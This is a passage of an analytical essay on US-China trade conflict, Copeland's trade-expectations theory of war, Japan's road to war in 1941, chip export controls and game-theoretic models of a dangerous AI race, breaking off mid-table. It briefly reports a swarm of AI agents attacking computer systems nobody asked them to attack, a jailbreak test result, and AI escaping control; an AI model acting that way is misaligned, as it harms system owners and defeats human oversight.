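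On 30 October 2025 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend most of the autumn's measures for a year. The United States also cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. China's April licensing rules stayed in force.

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. On 9 November China formally extended its pause on the rare-earth rules, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). China also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and a 10% tariff in place, according to *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin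 Talks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Progress beyond the truce has been slow. The two governments have agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported no changes to tariffs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips as one of the strains on the relationship.

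Both governments have meanwhile prepared for further economic conflict. Porter reports that the Trump administration is putting hundreds of millions of dollars into mining and processing critical minerals, and is working harder to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. China has announced its own export restrictions on AI chips and solar technology, and has threatened to punish countries that try to reduce their dependence on its minerals.

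### Did mutual pain produce the truce?

Xu thinks both governments stepped back because they had learned that escalation was costly and unsustainable. The sequence of events supports him, since each side backed down only after the other had shown that it could do serious damage. Setser describes how, in the same year, the Trump administration made the European Union accept high tariffs and lower its own. The EU had nothing as threatening as China's rare-earth controls, and it got worse terms than China did. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU says it gave way for fear of losing American military protection, which China doesn't need.

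According to Setser, China also closed its market to many American goods, counting on farm states to put pressure on the White House. The harm that mattered was therefore partly political, since a president who worries about soybean growers may respond to a loss that hardly shows in national income. The bargaining model would leave this out because it uses a single cost for the whole nation.

"Mutually assured economic pain" is a less stable deterrent than mutually assured destruction, because states can escape it. A country can end its dependence on foreign magnets or chips by spending money for several years, and a cut-off gives it a strong reason to start. This leverage therefore weakens when a government uses it and may weaken even if it doesn't, so a government that expects to lose it soon has some reason to use it now.

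Companies may slow governments' efforts to turn supply chains into weapons. In *Wars without Gun Smoke*, Chen and Evers (2023) studied how businesses respond to these efforts during a power transition, when a rising state challenges a dominant one. High-value businesses in the dominant state tend to resist because they bear the costs, while low-value businesses in the rising state tend to cooperate because they benefit.

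Nvidia has lobbied hard to keep selling chips in China, and in Long's model, American chipmakers would lose heavily from a complete break. China's rare-earth refiners earn little compared with the industries that depend on them, so they look more like the kind of firm that cooperates with its government. If the pattern holds, business restrains Washington more than Beijing. Even in America, though, companies have mostly delayed or narrowed export controls and have not been able to stop them. The pattern may also change as more Chinese firms sell expensive products abroad and have more to lose.

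### Self-sufficiency as a security dilemma

Porter quotes Xi openly stating China's strategy during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" so that foreigners would not dare to cut off its supplies. The Biden administration described its own controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence," meaning strict limits on a few military technologies and open trade in the rest. Both policies had a defensive purpose, but each gave the other side a reason to feel less safe.

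Governments find it hard to tell defensive economic preparations from offensive ones, as they do with weapons. A stockpile of rare-earth magnets protects a country from an embargo, but it also lets that country impose an embargo with less fear of retaliation. American fighter jets, submarines and missiles all contain these magnets, so a rare-earth refinery that American officials see as insurance can look to Chinese officials like preparation for a long war. A Chinese factory for advanced chips can look just as threatening to American officials.

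The bargaining model can quantify Pham and Scholten's argument that self-sufficiency removes a restraint on war. Suppose again that states A and B would lose a combined 0.1 in trade if they went to war, split equally, and that either can eliminate its own share of the loss by becoming self-sufficient.

| Who has become self-sufficient | A's demand | B keeps | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.35 | 25% |
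| B only | 0.625 | 0.375 | 31.25% |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.35 | 37.5% |

B has a reason to become self-sufficient, even though this makes war more likely, because it then gets a better offer. A then has the same reason. Once both are self-sufficient, the offer returns to its original level and the chance of war has risen by half. The table leaves out the cost of self-sufficiency, which would be very high for chips.

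Many realists would reject the assumption that fear of losing trade restrains states, and they might welcome economic separation. Waltz wrote that two states with no interdependence would have nothing to fight about. That may be true of states that never meet, but China and the United States would still disagree over Taiwan and have missiles that can reach each other. The period of separation could be especially dangerous, because each side would be losing leverage while still vulnerable to the other's.

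Xu proposes limiting de-risking so that it doesn't become full decoupling. Porter wants the two governments to agree on which security risks justify blocking a supply chain, so that they don't block one over an ordinary commercial dispute. Either would help, but both require governments to deliberately leave some vulnerabilities in place, which is easier to accept for solar panels than for missile magnets.

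### Whether coercion leads to war or replaces it

Porter thinks the economic conflict could well turn into a military one, though the United States and China have used tariffs and export controls against each other since 2018 without fighting. In October 2025 China responded to a serious grievance with licensing rules and got much of what it wanted. A government with no economic way to respond might have had to choose between giving in and threatening force. But eight years is a short time, and nuclear weapons might have kept the peace between the two countries regardless of their trade.

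The case of Iran shows that economic pressure doesn't reliably replace force. Farrell and Newman open with the American decision in 2018 to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimpose sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. Feffer (2026) notes in *The Dawn of a New Cold War* that by 2026 the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. The sanctions may not have caused the war, since the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme was much older, but they didn't settle that dispute. The stronger side turned to force in this case, whereas realists worry mainly that a desperate target will.

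Economic coercion failed in a different way against Russia. Western governments threatened severe sanctions before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and imposed them afterward. Setser observes that Russia could keep fighting as long as it found buyers for its oil. Economic coercion can probably replace force in disputes over tariffs or technology, where the target can give way with bearable losses. It is much less likely to do so when a leader wants territory and has decided to accept the losses needed to take it.

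There is little sign so far that either side will fight to secure supplies, although Mearsheimer's argument suggests they would. Trump's demands for Greenland, which has large deposits of rare earths, come closest, though he gave mainly military reasons. Washington has mostly tried to end its dependence by spending money. Capturing mines would help little, because China's main advantage is in refining, and a country that captured one would still need somewhere to process the ore. Taiwan's chip factories are a harder case to judge, because China claims the island regardless of them.

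Coercion may do more damage by intensifying the AI race. Each embargo strengthens the argument that a country must lead in AI or be at its rival's mercy, and that argument leaves little room for caution. Decoupling also weakens the panopticon effect. While Chinese developers rely on Nvidia chips, American officials can learn something about how much computing power they have, despite smuggling. As China moves to its own chips, American officials will learn less and may race harder as a result. But economic bargaining also gave the two governments an occasion to discuss a danger that neither can handle alone. According to ChinaTechNews, the talks that extended the truce also covered a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

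A target's response also depends on whether it sees a way to get its supplies back. Under China's 2025 controls, Beijing could issue licences again as soon as Washington relented, and Washington had reason to think Beijing would. In 1941, Japan's leaders saw no acceptable way to regain American oil, and they chose to attack.

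## The case that expectations of future trade decide

Japan relied heavily on American trade in the 1920s and got on well with the United States. It still relied on that trade in 1941, when it attacked. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that such reversals come from changes in what leaders expect of future trade. While they expect to keep getting the goods and markets they need, dependence gives them a reason to behave moderately, because trade is making their country stronger. If they come to expect a cut-off, they foresee a decline that looks steeper the more they depend on trade, and war may then seem the lesser evil.

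McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate the book with Copeland, who explains how he measures dependence. A country that produces 100 units on its own might produce 110 with trade. If its partner then stops trading, output falls to 85 rather than 100, because the country has specialised and let go of industries it now needs. Its dependence is 25, the whole drop from 110 to 85. A partner whose output would fall from 107 to 95 has a dependence of only 12, so it can more easily threaten to stop trading. Copeland complains that supporters of the commercial peace count only the gain of 10, while realists count only the loss of 15 compared with never having traded.

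Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that the country could rebuild its lost industries and get back to 100. Copeland replied that this might take five years, by which time its rivals could have grown to between 115 and 130. He assumes that leaders care only about their state's long-term security, so they fear falling behind. His reply is stronger for AI than for most goods, because a government that believes superintelligence is near may not think it has five years.

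### How dependence and expectations combine

Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state, a cut-off would cost it 20, and its leaders think trade will continue with probability q. Peace is then worth

10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

If war is worth −3, the state prefers war once q falls below about 0.57. Doubling the state's dependence doubles the value of peace, whether that value is positive or negative.

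| Chance that trade continues (q) | Value of peace | Value of peace with twice the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −10 |

If both states put the probability that trade will continue at 0.9, the more dependent state has twice as much reason to keep the peace as the less dependent one. If both put it at 0.6, only the more dependent state fights, although war is worth −3 to each.

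The formula does not include how much the two states trade today. Copeland points out that the United States and the Soviet Union traded little in 1972–74, but the prospect of more trade helped improve relations. Germany traded a great deal before 1914 but feared that others would shut it out.

Benjamin Fordham, the book's sharpest critic in the exchange, thinks this is the old argument about opportunity cost, properly stated. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, likewise notes that a state deciding whether to fight can give up only future trade. Copeland calls his theory realist, but that label matters less than the negative numbers in the table. In the usual version of the argument, trade can only make war less attractive, whereas in Copeland's version past trade can leave a state so exposed that peace has a negative value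 for it.

In the example, trade is large compared with the cost of fighting, which is unusual. Gartzke finds that since 1945, fewer than 4% of pairs of states have traded so much that losing the trade would fundamentally change the cost of a war.

### Japan's road to war

In the Bloomberg podcast interview *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland traces Japan's change of course to the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, which raised American tariffs. Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, the next year. He probably blames the tariff too much, since raw silk, Japan's main export to America, stayed duty-free, and the Depression would have ruined the silk trade anyway. But Japanese leaders had less reason than before to count on foreign markets.

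Oil was the import Japan could least do without. It bought 90% of its oil abroad, and 75 to 80% of that came from the United States, according to the Star-Advertiser, a Honolulu newspaper. So the United States, which opposed Japan's war in China, supplied about 70% of all its oil.

Washington cut off this trade in stages. In January 1940 it ended a 1911 commercial treaty. In July Congress authorised President Franklin Roosevelt to restrict exports needed for defence, and he stopped sales of high-octane fuel to Japan, as Defense Media Network recounts. A ban on scrap iron followed in the autumn. Japan continued to buy ordinary oil for another year.

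The last stage came in July 1941. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, begins its account with a conference before the Emperor on 2 July, where Japan's leaders decided to keep talking to Washington but also to take control of Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and America. On 24 July Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it would leave the colony neutral. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina the next day, which put Singapore and the oil of the Dutch East Indies within reach. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, leaving Japan with no dollars to pay for oil. Because Britain and the Dutch backed the freeze, it amounted to a blockade.

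American officials knew the danger. Military planners had objected that a freeze might force Japan to fight for oil, according to *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of Morton's history of strategy in the Pacific. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, wrote that the "obvious conclusion" of such reprisals was "eventual war".

After the freeze, Japan's leaders had limited time to decide whether to fight. Admiral Osami Nagano told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for 18 months of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the economic planning board, expected the blockade to bring Japan to collapse within two years and urged the government to choose quickly between war and peace. Nagano doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory before the oil ran out, so he advised dropping the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. The army thought Japan had enough oil to fight and that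 leaving the alliance might not change American policy.

The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, proposed on 6 August that he and Roosevelt meet in person. Washington replied on the 17th that the two governments would have to settle their differences first. The war minister, General Hideki Tojo, took this as proof that the Americans would never yield. Konoye resigned in October and Tojo succeeded him. A conference on 5 November gave the diplomats until early December, according to *From Dialogue to War* on the history blog Friar Musings. The Emperor approved war on 1 December.

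Copeland has read the records of the Tokyo conferences from June 1940 to November 1941. He finds that the men who wanted a deal stayed in control through three rounds of talks, and that military hotheads did not take over. Japan turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not restore the oil supply. Japan's leaders rated their chances of final victory as low, so in terms of the example, war was worth very little to them, though still more than peace without oil.

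Shea asked why, if fear of a cut-off causes wars, Japan didn't attack before the oil stopped. Copeland answers that governments try diplomacy first, so after July Japan's decision depended on its chance of getting the oil back. That is reasonable, but if a state may attack either when it fears a cut-off or months after one, the theory gives little guidance on when to expect the attack.

### The army and the war in China

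Many historians give more weight to Japan's army, which had wanted an empire long before other countries stopped selling Japan oil. Morton writes that the army came to dominate politics in 1936 and that its programme became government policy. The programme called for a firm position on the Asian mainland, which meant conquering China, and for expansion into south-east Asia to get bases and raw materials. Over the next five years the army grew from 20 divisions to 50.

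Japan's preparations for war in the south also predate the freeze. By January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya, two ministries were printing occupation money, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan decided on 2 July to risk war with Britain and America, more than three weeks before the freeze.

The dispute over China also made a deal hard to reach. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from there, and Morton thinks the military leaders would never have agreed. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had already helped determine who was making the decisions. The men who remained cared so much about Japan's standing as a great power that they would fight a war many of them expected to lose. Copeland's claim that these men disagreed about war with America is compatible with Fordham's claim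 that a different group might have left China.

Copeland's explanation for Roosevelt's refusal to compromise weakens his case more than these objections do. He believes that Japan would have used any restored oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was then barely holding off Germany, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions to turn Japan south instead. Shea replied that on this account Japan would have gone to war with or without the oil. In a response printed in McAllister and colleagues, Copeland agreed, and said the book sets out to explain why Japan fought the United States rather than Russia. If so, better trade expectations in 1941 would only have changed which country Japan attacked.

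Japan's expectations were also partly its own doing. The United States ended loans to Japan in January 1932 (Lehmann 2009), a few months after Japan invaded Manchuria, and froze Japan's assets a day after Japanese troops entered southern Indochina. Gartzke calls this problem reverse causation, in which states tend to trade less because they are heading for war. Pessimism about trade can therefore result from a conflict as well as cause one.

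Oil still explains the timing, which army politics does not. The army had wanted to expand for years, but the shrinking oil reserve forced a choice in late 1941, when even the navy's chief doubted that Japan could win. Morton gives both explanations, describing the war in China as a barrier to agreement that nobody could remove and the shortage of oil as the reason Japan was moving toward a wider war at all.

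### Forty periods since 1790

Copeland's evidence extends beyond Japan. He divided the history of great-power crises and wars from 1790 to 1991 into 40 "case periods" and used documents and other historians' work to judge what had driven each. He concluded that economic interdependence mattered in 30 of them. He then asked how often each theory at least partly explained the leaders' decisions. "Economic realism" is his name for Mearsheimer's view that dependent states grab what they need when they can.

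| Theory | Case periods it helps explain | Share of all 40 | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations | 26 | 65% | 87% |
| Economic realism | 11 | 28% | 37% |
| Commercial peace | 3 | 7% | 10% |

The shares of the 30 add up to more than 100% because two theories can each explain part of the same case.

Fordham doubts that the cases support such exact figures. The book never defines a great power. It treats China as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 and in two wars with Japan, but not in the Korean War, though Chinese troops fought American troops there. It splits the Cold War into 11 periods but counts all the Napoleonic Wars as one. For nine years of war in revolutionary Europe, it offers only two citations to other political scientists.

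Copeland has decent answers to most of these objections. He separated the cases by three criteria: sharp changes in the risk of war, the region in dispute, and how independent the cases were of each other. He counted Napoleon's wars once because they fit his theory and he didn't want to inflate his score. He had credited the two wars between China and Japan to rival theories, so dropping them would raise his theory's share of the cases from 65% to 68%. But he both invented the theory and judged the cases, and he had to infer leaders' trade expectations in 1853 or 1904 from his own reading of the archives.

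His choice of cases is a bigger problem, above all for the bottom row of the table. If trade prevents wars, most of its successes are crises that never happened, and a list of crises leaves them out. Fordham's example is Britain and the United States, which stayed at peace after a dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Gartzke adds that trade may keep states from becoming rivals. Copeland follows each crisis from its beginnings and includes some periods when tension eased, such as the end of the Cold War, but his cases are still mainly crises. The 7% is therefore poor evidence against the commercial peace, while the 87% is better evidence for the narrower claim that when great powers did clash over trade, their leaders were usually worried about the future.

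The theory also needs to explain where those worries come from. Gartzke objects that the book says too little about what leaders believe about trade, even though its explanation of war depends on those beliefs. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, look for a cause in the balance of power. In their theory, a strong state can limit a weaker one's ability to invest and grow, and the weaker state may then prefer war even while it is rising. The danger is greater when institutions do little to bind the strong state and when the weaker one has only a small sphere of influence. That describes Japan in the 1930s fairly well. American controls on AI chips, which aim to hold back China's progress, are a similar constraint.

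### Oil then, chips now

In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) compares China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. China got more than 90% of its high-tech chips from Taiwan, and he thought it could not catch up with the United States without them. He warned that if Chinese officials suspected Washington was about to cut off the supply, they might decide to take the island before decline set in. He notes that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if America imposed sanctions like those on Russia. He advised assuring Beijing that it would keep getting chips from Taiwan, though not the Dutch machines needed to make them.

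Two months later Washington did part of what he had warned against when it barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. China did not attack. This doesn't refute him, since China could still buy most other kinds of Taiwanese chip. But China's leaders had lost access to a good they consider vital, and they responded with subsidies and export controls.

Part of the reason may be that chips are easier to replace than oil. Japan tried to make fuel from coal in the 1930s and largely failed, and its warships could not sail without fuel. A Chinese AI developer that can't get Nvidia's best chips can use a larger number of weaker ones, though this costs more and uses more electricity. The chip cut-off is also incomplete, whereas Japan had no large-scale supply of smuggled oil in 1941. Pham and Scholten report that Washington has cleared sales of Nvidia's H200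 chip to about ten Chinese companies, and Kuo and Kuo (2026), in *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, discuss the alleged diversion of restricted Nvidia chips to China through a firm in Singapore.

A stockpile of chips also lasts longer than a stockpile of oil. Japan's ships burned oil, so every month of blockade brought its fleet closer to stopping. Chips keep working for years, so China faces no deadline like Nagano's 18 months, by which it must act or lose the means to. It can still fall behind as its rivals install newer chips each year, but that pressure builds more slowly, unless its leaders come to think the race will soon be over.

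The biggest difference is whether an attacker can seize the goods. The worked example valued war at −3 without saying why. Suppose that fighting costs 7 whatever the result, and has an 80% chance of securing the supplies. War is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 7 = −3

Japan could reasonably put its chance of securing oil at about 80%, because an army that captures an oilfield can pump the oil. Pham and Scholten argue that chips are different, since a captured factory would still need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals. If the chance of securing working supplies is only 10%, war is worth −24, which is worse than the −20 from losing the trade for certain. On these numbers, China would have no economic reason to invade for chips, even if it were sure of losing the trade. Copeland himself notes that an attack might destroy the factories. China could still want Taiwan for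 other reasons.

Nuclear weapons widen the gap. The United States could destroy China quickly, whereas Japan's leaders could hope to fight a limited war against a country that lacked the weapons to do this to Japan. So the cost of fighting is far above 7, at least for a government that expects the war to escalate.

China also has bargaining power that Japan lacked in 1941. America's main import from Japan was silk, which Americans could do without. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* describes China's hold on rare earths as its most significant economic weapon against the United States. Beijing can therefore try to regain lost trade by threatening to cut off exports.

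### What Copeland expects of China

By 2025 Copeland was less worried. He told Bloomberg that he thought an attack on Taiwan was very unlikely for economic reasons. Exports and imports together equal 38% of China's national income, and the Communist Party needs growth to stay in power. He cited an estimate that sanctions after an invasion would shrink the economy by about 17%. He now recommends a parallel with Britain's treatment of its American colonies between 1750 and 1776, when a declining power held back a rising one and drove it to revolt.

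He also said he favoured continued limits on the most advanced technology. This is hard to reconcile with his theory, because such limits lead Beijing to expect that it will not get a good it considers essential. He tries to resolve this by looking at trade as a whole, and thinks China will stay moderate if it believes that Washington is not seeking full decoupling. Yet in the same interview he argued that some goods matter far more than their share of trade suggests, just as petrol is a tiny part of a car's weight but the car won't move without it. Chinese leaders today have good reason to be pessimistic about getting AI chips and fairly optimistic about selling cars and solar panels. Copeland doesn't settle which of these expectations should govern their behaviour, so almost any Chinese policy could be made to fit his theory.

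The general outlook is not very reassuring either. In September 2026 Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University told Trivium China that relations were in an unstable equilibrium and would snap back to something much more contentious. The two governments agreed to a one-year truce in October 2025 but have since extended it by only two months, so neither can count on it for long. The theory also applies to Washington. Copeland suggests that the United States might become more aggressive in Africa or Latin America if it feared losing raw materials.

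If expectations matter this much, the terms of a restriction may be as important as its size. Pham and Scholten want export controls to carry expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, so that Beijing can see a way back to normal trade. Japan's experience suggests a limit to this, since Washington's terms in 1941 were clear enough but Japan's leaders would not accept them. Selling China more chips now would reassure it faster than any promise about the future, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power to race with.

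## The case that trade spreads the dangerous technology

The commercial peace, the coercion view and Copeland's theory are mainly about war. Many people who want to keep advanced chips out of China worry more that Chinese developers would use them to build an AI that escapes its makers' control or serves a hostile government. Trade can bring either outcome closer even when the two countries are at peace. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in January 2026 that selling such chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is loose, because most buyers use AI chips for ordinary work, but Amodei thinks that enough chips could train a system as dangerous as a weapon.

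### Chips and the leader's margin

Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI models get steadily better as developers use more computing power to train them. Better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold each year, but developers spend the savings on more capable models and keep buying chips. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

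China has plenty of engineers, electricity and data, and foreign governments can do little about that. They have more control over chips, which pass through a few chokepoints. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Smuggling is a problem for this argument. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 comes to about $16 billion, at a rough price of $25,000 per H100. That is still far fewer chips than the millions Amodei had in mind.

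A later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that developers should slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. But he adds that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, or the Chinese companies will overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines this condition at length. If chip sales cut the lead from twelve months to four, American companies could spend at most four months on safety instead of twelve.

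Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the American lead at several months or more, and estimates that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that Chinese developers would probably be less careful if they led. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about which country's developers would lose control of a superintelligence.

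Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the company's estimates, but it doesn't refute the argument.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a different case for control, modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against a rival great power, they rely more on deterrence through the threat of sabotaging its AI projects. They share Amodei's concern about close races but do not make a permanent American lead the answer. They fear that officials in such a race might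 accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the assumption that the leader will use its lead for safety. American companies also race one another, and a bigger lead over China does nothing to slow that race. Amodei accepts this and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help. Ordinary safety work also may not need a large lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people propose would slow American AI by 1 or 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. A lead matters much more for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei now wants, but that is longer than the several months of lead he can count on.

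### The chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. This ruled out Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for link speed and based its limits on processing power, which ruled out the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory, making it good at running AI models but poor at training them.

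Joe Biden's last major chip export rule, in January 2025, would have capped sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May before it took effect. In April the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It allowed the sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them. In December Trump said he would also let China buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia would ship these chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

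Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing was holding the chips back. It let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

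In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again, saying it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting round the ban by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre anywhere now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though not to most American-owned buyers there.

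Nvidia announced the same week that it would stop selling the H200 in China, even though it still had permission. It had sold $2.4 billion of chips there under licence in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

### The effect on Chinese AI

The controls have limited China's computing power, which is a small fraction of America's. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who say that a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints, and one who described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives presumably want Washington to allow more sales, but they also have to reassure investors, so they have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

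Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones in capability than the difference in computing power would suggest. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from American companies, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run it or remove its safeguards.

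Anthropic attributes this mostly to evasion. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their leading models on banned chips in data centres in South-east Asia, which was legal because the rules covered sales but not rentals. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic says they opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

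Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed, so their success doesn't show that the controls failed. It does suggest that following takes fewer chips than leading, since a follower can copy methods and answers that the leader had to work out first. If so, denying chips would do more to keep China from getting ahead than to keep it from following closely. The evidence since 2022 is also a poor guide to what complete denial would do, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy at home, and the November rule is the first serious attempt to stop that.

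### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard mathematical model of the idea that a close race is dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Effort spent on safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

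A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins and have no reason to skimp on safety. When e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by a gap of Δ. The trailing team can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning is worth at most s − Δ to the trailing team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

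s ≤ Δ / e

When the gap (Δ) is smaller than the enmity (e), the leader can have a safety level of up to Δ/e without losing its place, so the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. Otherwise, the chance is zero. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 50%.

The race is safer when skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With enmity set at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% if capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If they are drawn between 0 and 2, the gaps between them are usually wider and the chance drops to about 42%.

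Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. In the first of these examples, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has less to gain from one. If both teams know the gap, the trailing team knows how much safety it must cut to catch up, and the leader must cut its own safety to keep the rival from overtaking it.

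This result depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that rule in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them. They also found that rivals have less reason to race if they learn that the gap between them is wide, but race harder if they learn that they are level. So losing information through decoupling is dangerous if American officials wrongly believe that a rival is close, but it might be safer than knowing the truth if the race really is close.

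*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) is more relevant to export controls because it examines what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. When rivals are evenly matched, a higher price makes the race safer only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. When one developer is more productive, subsidising that developer often improves safety more than subsidising the other. This gives some support to keeping chips with the leader.

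*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which a bigger potential disaster doesn't make both sides more careful. If a disaster would hit everyone no matter who caused it, a country gains no protection by waiting while its rival goes ahead, so its leaders may act as if the risk didn't exist. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue more hopefully that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium.

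### Two effects of selling chips

The model by Armstrong and his co-authors leaves out trade, but chip sales could affect both numbers in its formula. Sales would narrow the gap, because China is behind and short of chips. They might also reduce enmity, if trade makes each side less afraid of the other's success. The effect on enmity is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured it.

| Chip sales | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
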